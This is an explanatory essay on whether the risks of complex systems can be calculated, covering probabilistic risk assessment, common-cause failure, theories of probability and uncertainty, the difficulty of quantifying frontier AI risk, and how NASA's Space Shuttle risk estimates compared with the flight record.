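# Can the risks of complex technical systems, including AI, always be calculated?

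## How is the risk of a complex system calculated?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for calculating how likely a technical system is to do harm, and how much harm it would do. Engineers use it when they cannot rely on counts of past accidents, because the accidents they fear are rare or have never happened. They list the ways the system could fail, estimate how likely each step of each failure is, and combine the estimates. The method matured in the American nuclear industry in the 1970s and is now also used for spacecraft, chemical plants and offshore oil rigs. People have always disagreed about which systems it works for, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the debate. Defenders think a rough estimate is better than none if it is honestly labelled, while critics think that for some systems there is too little evidence for the estimate to mean anything.

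### Risk as a set of triplets

Most PRAs rest on a definition from two American engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer is a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* that it would do, and the risk *R* is the entire list:

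R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Many people define risk as probability times consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A 1-in-100 chance of killing one person and a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people both equal 0.01 expected deaths, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. So they kept the full list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and drew it as a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. More than forty years later, Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes risk by the spread of possible outcomes and their probabilities.

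Under this definition, risk also depends on what the person assessing it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching inside carried no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts build the list of scenarios using event trees, diagrams that trace what might happen after an initial fault, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. A small hypothetical reactor can illustrate both.

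Suppose a cooling pipe in this reactor springs a leak once in 100 years on average. Two safeguards protect the public from a leak: emergency pumps that replace the lost water, and a sealed containment building. The analyst writes the leak at the left of the page and draws a line from it that splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. If the pumps work, nothing further happens. If they fail, the core overheats, and the line splits again according to whether the building holds. For each of the three resulting paths, the analyst multiplies the leak's frequency by the probabilities along the path to get the path's frequency, and notes the damage at its end. Each path, with its frequency and damage, is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

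Reactor risk studies differ in how far they follow a possible accident. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) distinguishes three levels. Level 1 studies stop at damage to the core, Level 2 studies also cover the radioactive material that escapes, and Level 3 studies go on to injuries, deaths and economic losses.

The multiplication needs a probability for "the pumps fail". When a branch has no direct figure, the University of Idaho's teaching text on event trees recommends using a fault tree. The top line of the tree is the failure, in this case "no emergency cooling". The plant has two pumps, and either can cool the core alone, so cooling fails only if pump A *and* pump B fail. Engineers draw this as an AND gate. Each pump fails if its motor does not start *or* its switch does not close, which is an OR gate. The plant has records for motors and switches,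 so the tree can stop there.

If a pump's motor fails on 6 demands in 1,000 and its switch on 4, either failure stops the pump, so the two meet at an OR gate. The analyst adds their probabilities, which is almost exact when they are small, and finds that each pump fails on about 10 demands in 1,000, or 1 in 100. At an AND gate, where both pumps must fail, the analyst multiplies the pumps' probabilities and gets about 1 in 10,000. Multiplying them is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely.

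The tree is useful even without the numbers. Lunt explains in *Fault Tree Analysis* how analysts use it to find minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic faults that can cause the top failure. This tree has four: both motors, both switches, and the two pairings of one motor with the other motor's switch. Each requires two faults. If a cut set had only one fault, that fault alone could disable the whole system.

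### Failures that share a cause

Two pumps from the same factory, serviced by the same crew, may well fail together. This is called common-cause failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share a weakness or suffer the same event. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two similarly designed valves on parallel lines, with the same workload and surroundings, and warns that such failure "defeats redundancy".

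The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fixed share of each pump's failures, written β, comes from causes that disable both pumps, and that the rest are independent. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the sum for the two pumps runs as follows:

- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate causes: (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081
- Both pumps fail: 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 demand in 925

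That is eleven times as often as the independent calculation gave, although neither pump has become less reliable. In the fault tree, the shared cause appears as a fifth cut set with one member, and it contributes twelve times as much to the risk as the other four combined. With the shared cause, adding a third pump only lowers the chance that all the pumps fail from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999, whereas it would lower it to 1 in a million if the failures were independent.

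The error passes straight through the event tree. The table takes the containment building to fail in one core-damage accident out of ten.

| Scenario | Consequence | Frequency, pumps independent | Frequency, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, pumps work | Repairs | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 years |
| Leak, pumps fail, building holds | Ruined reactor | 1 in 1.1 million years | 1 in 103,000 years |
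| Leak, pumps fail, building fails | Radioactive release | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 925,000 years |

A tenth is a round figure for illustration. For American reactors, the share comes from a database of real failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from the years 2006 to 2020. When a motor-driven pump in a pair failed to start, both pumps failed in the same event about 1 time in 100. For failures caused by the surroundings, such as debris or extreme temperature, the share was about 3.5 in 100. With the overall share, the two pumps in the example would both fail on roughly 1 demand in 3,250, still three times as often as independence implies.

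These estimates are getting harder to make because, as the plants improve, analysts have fewer failures from which to estimate how often failures occur together. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year across the industry in 1997–2001 and about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if engineers knew that a pump fails on exactly 1 demand in 100, they could not say whether it will start the next time it is needed. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation. In practice the failure rate is also uncertain, and might be 1 in 50 or 1 in 200. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more evidence could reduce.

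Kaplan and Garrick separated the failure rate from uncertainty about it. They treated the rate as a frequency that a long enough run of trials would reveal, then put a probability curve over its possible values. The curve combines general engineering knowledge with the records of similar plants and the plant in question, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. For example, engineers' knowledge from elsewhere might carry about as much weight as one failure in 100 attempts to start a pump. If the plant's own pumps have then started 50 times without a failure, the estimate falls to about 1 in 150.

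A PRA may contain thousands of such curves, and analysts usually combine them using Monte Carlo simulation, which is repeated random sampling. A computer draws one value from each curve, calculates the risk from those values, and repeats the process. In one draw for the two pumps, the failure rate might be 1 in 200 and the shared fraction 5 per cent, so that both pumps fail on about 1 demand in 3,670. Another draw might give 1 in 50 and 20 per cent, so that both fail on about 1 demand in 235. No input was more than a factor of two from its central value, but the answers differ almost sixteenfold. After thousands of draws, the analyst has a range rather than a single number and can report, for instance, the value that 95 per cent of the answers fall below.

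Two pumps of the same make must get the same failure rate within each draw, because any mistake in the engineers' estimate for one also applies to the other. Drawing the rates separately would make the pair look safer than it is.

This simple scheme samples only the epistemic uncertainty. *Quantification of epistemic and aleatory uncertainties in level-1 probabilistic safety assessment studies* describes two nested loops that also account for chance. The outer loop draws values for the uncertain failure rates, and for each draw the inner loop simulates the random times at which parts fail and return to service.

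Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides epistemic uncertainty into three types: parameter uncertainty, about the numbers in the model; model uncertainty, about whether the model has the right form; and completeness uncertainty, about what the model leaves out. Monte Carlo simulation handles parameter uncertainty well, and analysts can extend it to model uncertainty by sampling among rival models. But it can't account for scenarios missing from the model, however many samples the computer draws.

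### How the method spread

Engineers wanted accident probabilities for decades before they could calculate them. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, begins its account of quantification in 1953 at Hanford, the American site that made plutonium for weapons. General Electric ran the site, and its statistics director proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and combine their probabilities. Eight months later the company recognised that it could not get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and their failure data did not suit the calculation.

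Bell Telephone Laboratories first used fault trees in 1962 to analyse the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005). These diagrams alone did not produce believable risk estimates. In the mid-1960s a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. According to Bartel, the Commission did not believe the estimate and traced much of the error to common-cause failures.

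The first full-scale PRA was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, better known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of more than 50 people who spent about three years on it and analysed two reactors in detail. In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the method but found that the study had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important. The commissions that investigated the accident then called for more risk assessment, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). By 2014, the National Research Council noted, every American nuclear plant had a PRA,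 although no rule required existing plants to have one.

NASA also returned to the method after an accident. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave NASA's missions an unacceptably low chance of success, which discouraged the agency from making such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

### What the method needs

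The early failures suggest that a PRA needs a complete list of scenarios, usable probabilities for their steps, and knowledge of how far those steps depend on one another. Hanford's engineers lacked the first two, and the contractor of the 1960s misjudged the dependence between steps.

Completeness is the hardest to establish. Garrick later wrote that if one criticism of quantitative risk analysis stands out, it is that the assessments are not complete. In 1981 he and Kaplan had offered a partial remedy, which was to add a line to the list, labelled "other", for everything that nobody had thought of. The analyst gives this line a probability like any other, based on the evidence that no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. This lets the analyst estimate how likely the omitted events are, but the estimate is only as good as the operating record, which is short for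 a new technology.

AI makes all three requirements harder to meet. Engineers assemble a reactor from pumps, valves and switches that they understand individually, whereas AI developers train a model by running an automatic procedure that adjusts billions or trillions of internal numbers until the model's output fits a mass of data. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe such systems as "grown" and note that their developers have no complete blueprint of the internal logic. An analyst therefore has no list of parts to check for possible failures. Historical data are scarce, and a model's behaviour in the laboratory is an uncertain guide to its behaviour elsewhere, so analysts have no equivalent of the plant's records for motors and switches. Dependence is also hard to measure. If a company uses one copy of a model to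 check another, both may fail together, like two pumps from the same factory, but the company has no database of past failures from which to estimate how often. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links between events. They still want developers to adapt event trees and fault trees to AI, because tracing the paths from hazard to harm can fill some of the gaps in knowledge.

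## Does every uncertain event have a probability?

An analyst who has no failure records can still ask an expert for a probability and use it in the calculation. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have argued for a century about what such a probability means. In 1921 two economists published books arguing that some uncertain events have no measurable probability. Within ten years a philosopher and a mathematician had answered that every event can have one, because a probability only has to describe what somebody believes.

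### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight tried to explain why businesses make profits. He noted that some champagne bottles burst in every cellar, but the share hardly changes, so the producer counts the loss as a cost, like wages, and adds it to the price. Insurers similarly turn fire losses into a regular cost for building owners by pooling them. If all uncertainty could be handled this way, competition would eliminate profits, so Knight looked for a kind that pooling could not remove.

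Knight sorted probabilities into three kinds by how alike the cases behind them are. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every way that matters, so anyone can work out the chance of a six without throwing it. Knight called this a priori probability. Buildings are only roughly alike, so nobody can deduce what share will burn next year, but an insurer can get a statistical probability by counting past fires. Knight called the third kind estimates. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging a factory calculates from whatever he can measure and then makes a judgement, but there are too few comparable factories to show how often such judgements are wrong.

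Knight admitted that the line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp. No event is wholly unique, so people can always group events if they accept loose enough similarities. Someone could count how many factory extensions have succeeded, though Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on the result. He thought people more often group one person's past judgements, as they do when they hire a manager with a good record.

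In his next chapter, Knight called the measurable kind "risk" and the unmeasurable kind "uncertainty", so his "risk" is narrower than Kaplan and Garrick's. He conceded that when only a single case is at stake, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. The manufacturer will still think in terms of so many successes in so many trials and act on that figure. Knight objected only to treating the figure as an objective fact, which he called "fatally misleading".

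### Keynes and the umbrella

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, treated a probability as the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. He argued that many such degrees have no number and that people cannot even rank some of them.

Keynes argued that an insurance quotation shows at most that a probability lies below some figure, because an underwriter only needs a premium higher than the probable loss. He was answering the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would put a price on almost anything. When the steamship *Waratah* vanished off South Africa, the rate for reinsuring her rose as time passed, fell when ships went out to search, rose again when some wreckage turned up, and fell when people remembered a ship that had drifted helpless for two months and survived. The quotations ran 75, 83 and 78 per cent, and Keynes attributed them largely to the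 whims of the people quoting.

Keynes thought lawyers had been subtler than philosophers about whether every uncertain event has a probability. In 1911 the Court of Appeal heard a case about a newspaper beauty contest. Readers' votes had cut 6,000 photographs to 50 finalists, and Seymour Hicks was to choose 12 winners from among them. One finalist sued because the organisers had not given her a reasonable opportunity to keep her appointment with him, and a jury awarded her £100. One of the judges put the average finalist's chance at about one in four and held that the jury was entitled to put a value on the loss. Keynes pointed out that this figure leaves out part of the evidence. The woman had come top of her district, which improved her chance by an amount nobody could state, and Hicks had his own taste in faces, so the judge could reach a number only by setting those facts aside.

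Keynes gave two examples of probabilities that people cannot rank. In the first, three sets of experiments each support a different general law. One set is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and the third supports a law that is wider in scope. He saw no answer to which law is the most probable. In the second, someone is going for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and a sensible person decides on a whim whether to take an umbrella. Better arithmetic would not help, because nobody had proposed even an impractical method of calculating such probabilities.

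Sixteen years later, Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, contrasted roulette, which he did not count as uncertain, with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. He wrote of the war and the copper price, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had a list of outcomes and probabilities to add up. Economists now speak of radical uncertainty when the evidence supports no particular probability, or when nobody has thought of some of the outcomes.

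### Credences as betting prices

Between 1926 and 1931, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a different view, that a probability is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim. They proposed to measure it by the bets that person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains. Someone who would buy it at any price below £70, and sell it at any price above, has a credence of 70 per cent in rain.

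According to Ramsey and de Finetti, a person's credences must fit together so that no set of bets guarantees a loss. De Finetti called this coherence. To show that a broker can profit from arbitrary figures, Keynes reported that Lloyd's quoted £60 for a policy paying £100 if Woodrow Wilson won the American presidential election of 1912, £30 for the same policy on Taft and £20 on Roosevelt. A merchant whose own credences were 60, 30 and 20 per cent would think each policy fairly priced and would be willing to buy all three for £110. At most one of the men could win, so he would get back £100 at best and lose at least £10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and Ramsey and de Finetti drew their rule from losses of this kind.

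The laws of probability follow from it. In de Finetti's scheme, which Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, sets out formally, a person names a price *p* for a bet on an event, as a fraction of the stake, and an opponent then chooses the stake *c*. If *c* is positive, the person sells the bet, and if it is negative, the person buys. Suppose the person also names a price *q* for a bet that the event will not happen, and the opponent sets the same stake on both. Exactly one of the two bets pays out, so the person's total gain is the same either way:

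gain = c(p + q − 1)

If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.4, the opponent sets *c* at −£100 and the person loses £10. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the opponent sets *c* at +£100 and the person again loses £10. The person is safe from this only when *p* and *q* add up to 1, which is the ordinary rule for the probabilities of an event and its opposite.

None of this depends on repetition, so the success of Knight's factory extension can have a probability, just as the roll of a die can. According to *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event*, de Finetti's answer to people who tie probability to repeated events is that coherence is enough to justify a probability.

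Avoiding a Dutch book is a weak requirement, though. One engineer may put the chance of a meltdown at a reactor next year at 1 in 10, while another looking at the same reactor puts it at 1 in 10 million. As long as each assigns the remaining probability to "no meltdown", nobody can make a Dutch book against either of them.

The scheme also requires a single price at which a person will both buy and sell a bet, but most people's buying and selling prices differ. De Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage addressed this problem in 1962. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report that de Finetti and Savage conceded that nobody really accepts every bet the scheme calls for. The two men attributed the gap to people's incomplete knowledge of their own opinions. They compared this to knowing only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, which gives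 only a range for its area even though the triangle has a definite one. Keynes would have rejected the comparison, because he thought a probability might have no definite numerical value.

De Finetti and Savage also argued that vagueness about probabilities costs money. Suppose a person can buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, each pay €100 if some event happens. The other hundred have the same prices and each pay €100 if it does not. Someone who puts the event's probability at 63 per cent buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. Someone who will say only that the probability is between 53 and 73 per cent buys the 53 cheapest on the event and the 27 cheapest against it, and ends up €90 worse off whatever happens. But the precise bettor's advantage comes entirely from 20 extra tickets that together cost €910 and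 are certain to pay €1,000. Anyone could see that those tickets are a bargain without giving the event a probability, precise or vague. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the example because it assumes that the vague bettor judges each ticket in isolation.

### Ellsberg's urn

Savage had already built the betting idea into a theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet seven conditions, or axioms, chooses as if they gave each event a single probability and picked the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to them of its outcomes, weighted by probability. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described a situation in which many reasonable people break the axioms on purpose.

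An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a player chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

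Most people prefer A to B and D to C, so in both cases they take the bet with known odds. Now suppose that a player has credences *r*, *b* and *y* in red, black and yellow. Every winning bet pays the same $100, so the player should prefer whichever bet is likelier to win:

- A over B: r > b
- D over C: b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r

No value of *b* satisfies both. Choosing A makes sense if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls, and choosing D makes sense if it holds more than 30. Savage's axioms rule out choosing both because a yellow ball pays the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so the chance of drawing one should not affect either choice.

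Ellsberg put the choices to colleagues, many of them leading theorists, rather than running a laboratory experiment. He let them reconsider once they saw the conflict with the axioms. Some, such as the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage, violated them and stood by their choices. Experimenters in the 1960s and 1970s found that such violations were common and systematic.

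Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, was drawn to the common choices himself but used a coin flip to argue that they are a mistake. One package of bets gives the player A on heads and D on tails, and another gives B on heads and C on tails. Whatever colour is drawn from the urn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of $100. Yet someone who prefers A to B and D to C seems bound to prefer the first package. Ellsberg replied that Raiffa had changed the problem. That seems right, because people disliked B and C for depending on the unknown proportion of black balls, and with the coin that proportion no longer affects the chance of winning.

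The common choices also follow a simple rule. For each bet, the player averages the chance of winning under her best guess, say that a third of the balls are black, with the chance in the worst case. The more she trusts the guess, the more weight she gives it. With equal weights, A is worth 1/3 and B is worth 1/6, while C is worth 1/2 and D is worth 2/3, so she prefers A to B and D to C.

So the urn example suggests a gap in the theory more than a lapse in reasoning. A player can assign black a probability of 1/3 and satisfy Savage's axioms. But the player also assigns 1/3 to red, knowing how many balls are red, and the number alone does not show that difference. Savage had admitted that he could not capture the difference between probabilities people feel sure of and those they do not. An analyst could record it by drawing a curve over the possible proportions of black balls, as Kaplan and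 Garrick did for failure rates, but for a single draw the curve would average out to one number again.

### Small worlds

Ellsberg's players at least know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Savage's theory always requires such a list, covering every possible state of the world and the result of each act in each state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so there are two states, three acts and six results, including a lost omelette and an extra saucer to wash.

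Savage called a simplified description like this a small world. He thought it ridiculous to try to plan a whole life by listing everything that might happen, and believed that even a picnic or a game of chess could not be planned this way. People have to reason within a small world instead. He also saw that a small world could satisfy all his axioms and still give different probabilities from a fuller description. He doubted that this would often mislead anyone, but he could not offer a workable test for whether a small world had this problem.

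The cook's table leaves out an egg that looks and smells fresh but carries salmonella. A cook who assigns probabilities of 95 per cent to "good" and 5 per cent to "rotten" is coherent but may still poison the guests. The event tree for the small reactor is also a small world. It covers a leak, a pump failure and damage to the building, but not an earthquake that causes all three at once.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

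In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the British economists John Kay and Mervyn King criticised their profession for applying small-world methods to the large world. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues use the term "radical uncertainty" to describe the risks of the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier AI. They interpret Knight as writing about events that people can list but cannot give probabilities to, although he also briefly mentioned events so revolutionary that nobody expected them. They argue that analysts cannot even complete the list of possible events for frontier AI.

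Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to people. Doctors needed more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, tests and reporting systems behind that knowledge. With AI, even a harm that people have already named can be hard to describe. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, it is unclear what the weapon would be, how the attacker would use it and how much damage it would do. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose writing scenarios regularly to shrink the last group.

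Bayesians, who follow Ramsey and de Finetti and revise their credences by Bayes' theorem, can answer the purely mathematical objection that probabilities need a complete list of outcomes. They give a credence to a catch-all, "something else", as Kaplan and Garrick do with their "other" line. When someone thinks of a new scenario, they take its probability from the catch-all and keep the odds among the old scenarios the same. Carpenter and colleagues themselves model catastrophes, including unimagined ones, as a random process.

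A probability for a catch-all such as "something else" becomes a problem when new evidence arrives. Suppose a pump has stopped, and an engineer gives 60 per cent to a motor fault, 30 per cent to a switch fault and 10 per cent to something else. She then finds an odd residue that either named fault would leave only 1 time in 1,000. To apply Bayes' theorem, she also needs the chance of finding the residue if the cause is something else, and "something else" is too vague for her to work that out. The catch-all stays at 10 per cent if she enters 1 in 1,000, but rises to 92 per cent if she enters 1 in 10.

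She could instead ask how often surprises have happened before. An old formula, the rule of succession, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that something will happen again if it has happened *n* times out of *n*. After 50 years without an unlisted accident, the formula puts the chance of one next year at 1 in 52, but after only one year it would be 1 in 3. Keynes thought it absurd to draw odds of 2 to 1 from one instance, and with so short a record the answer depends almost entirely on the formula. The record is also a poor guide for frontier AI because developers keep replacing the models, so last year's experience concerns different systems.

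Even a reliable estimate of how often unlisted catastrophes happen would give only part of the risk. The simplest insurance model of catastrophe, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, adds up the damage from a random number of events. To use it, an insurer must also know how much damage each event might do, which nobody can know about an event that hasn't been described.

### Three senses of "calculable"

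People who call a risk calculable may mean that someone can assign the event a probability, that evidence narrows the range of plausible probabilities, or that someone can compute the probability from a model of the system. A risk can be calculable in one of these senses but not in another.

| Event | Can someone assign a number? | Does the evidence narrow it? | Can someone compute it from a model? |
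|---|---|---|---|
| A six on a fair die | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fire in a given class of building | Yes | Yes, through insurers' records | Not in Knight's view |
| A black ball from Ellsberg's urn | Yes | Only to between 0 and 2/3 | No, because the proportion is unknown |
| A reactor catastrophe, as calculated in the mid-1960s | Yes | Very little | Yes |
| An AI catastrophe that nobody has imagined | Yes, within "something else" | Very little | No |

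Knight and de Finetti disagree less than they seem to. Knight accepted that the manufacturer would give a probability, and de Finetti's coherence requirement allows two people with the same evidence to give different ones. The main disagreement is about how to act on a probability that the evidence barely constrains. A follower of Savage treats it like any other probability, while most people faced with Ellsberg's urn would rather bet on odds they know.

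Having a model also does not determine whether people can reliably estimate an event's probability. The reactor contractor of the 1960s had a model, but the Atomic Energy Commission did not believe the result. Knight's fire insurers had no theory of which building would burn, but they had counted enough fires to set a premium.

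## How well have calculated risks matched the accidents that followed?

People can test a calculated risk by counting the accidents that follow it. The test is slow for the systems that matter most, because they rarely fail and their owners usually redesign them when they do. Still, the Space Shuttle, other rockets and nuclear reactors have operated long enough to allow a rough comparison. Accidents have usually been more frequent than calculated, often by a factor of two to ten, and by far more where managers replaced the failure data with their own judgement.

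### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews. *Challenger* broke up during launch in 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its solid-fuel boosters. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the first accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman preferred to start from the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed on 121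 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. He estimated a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two such rockets as boosters, which roughly doubled the risk per flight.

*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) reports that an early study found the boosters were the greatest danger, with a launch failure rate of about 1 in 40. NASA replaced that rate with an assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and called this engineering judgement. The managers' optimistic figures did not come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), so they are poor evidence against the method.

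*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects other estimates made over the life of the programme. The table adds Feynman's two figures and the flight record.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | Before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | Before *Challenger* | About 1 in 100 |
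| Contractor, using engineering judgement | 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Contractor, using more failure data | 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first PRA, covering part of the vehicle | 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| A similar partial analysis | 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs | 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Flight record | 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

The chance of losing two or more crews in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate, and 39 per cent by the engineers'.

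The full PRAs match the record well. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, calculated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and compared it with the two losses in the 129 flights up to then. This comparison was a weak test, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model, and it described a vehicle that NASA had already made safer.

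In 2011 NASA's analysts used the model to calculate how dangerous past Shuttle flights had been, given the Shuttle's design at each stage of its history and everything learned since. Matsumura, Haftka and Kim list the results in *Effectiveness of Accident Investigations of the Space Shuttle for Safety Improvement*: 1 in 12 for the first flight, 1 in 10 from the fifth flight up to *Challenger*, 1 in 17 for the next flight and 1 in 90 near the end of the program.

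The newspaper Florida Today reported a different figure for the first flight in February 2011, seven months before NASA's analysts presented their paper. It gave a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reproduced the story, which probably drew on an earlier version of the same study. The early risk falls slightly with time in the newspaper's account but rises in the paper. Ejection seats may explain the difference. NASA decided to remove them in 1982, just before the fifth flight, according to The Space Review's *STS-5 and the impact of Apollo-era decision-making*, and a NASA follow-up, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists disabling the seats among the changes that raised the risk. An analysis that did not count the seats' benefit would make the first four flights look more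 dangerous. Whatever the reason, the difference between the newspaper's 11 per cent and the paper's 8 per cent is small for an estimate of this kind.

A more serious worry is that both figures may be too high. Matsumura and colleagues note that a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight implies a 91 per cent chance of losing a crew before the 25th flight, yet NASA lost none in that period. If the hindsight figures applied to all 135 flights, NASA would have been expected to lose about five crews, with roughly a one in ten chance of losing two or fewer.

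### Known risk and total risk

Benjamin and colleagues used the hindsight model to estimate unmodelled risk, meaning the risk from scenarios that an assessment left out or badly underrated. They did it in four steps:

1. Take the total risk before a given flight from the hindsight model, which includes what the two accidents taught.
2. Find the dangers that the accidents exposed, which are debris striking the heat shield at launch and a booster failing. Replace their probabilities with the low ones that analysts gave them after NASA had made its repairs.
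3. Add up the list again to get the known risk, which is roughly what a careful PRA would have found at the time.
4. Divide the total risk by the known risk.

The second step depends on the assumption that someone who did not understand the weakness in the boosters would have thought them about as safe as they became once NASA had fixed it.

Matsumura and colleagues list the ten largest dangers just before the *Challenger* flight, so readers can follow the sum. The last column uses the low values from Benjamin and colleagues.

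| Danger | Total risk | Known risk |
|---|---|---|
| Debris hits the heat shield at launch | 1 in 22 | 1 in 940 |
| A booster fails | 1 in 25 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Meteoroids or orbital debris hit the Shuttle | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |
| A main engine fails | 1 in 190 | 1 in 190 |
| Six smaller dangers together | 1 in 275 | 1 in 275 |
| All ten | 1 in 10 | 1 in 63 |

The total risk is about six times the known risk. Benjamin and colleagues used the full model and calculated a ratio of about five. They calculated a ratio of about three before the 87th flight, when NASA had redesigned the boosters but had not solved the foam problem.

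Benjamin and colleagues point out that engineers knew before the accidents that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the Shuttle. They underrated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had survived. On one of those flights, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the O-rings were not designed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety.

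The doubts about the hindsight model also apply to the multiplier of five. That multiplier implies a known risk of about 1 in 50 before the 25th flight, but the record by the end of that flight was one loss in 25. Based on that record, the multiplier would be about two, although a single accident is weak evidence. The method also cannot find a danger that is still unrecognised, because such a danger is missing from both columns.

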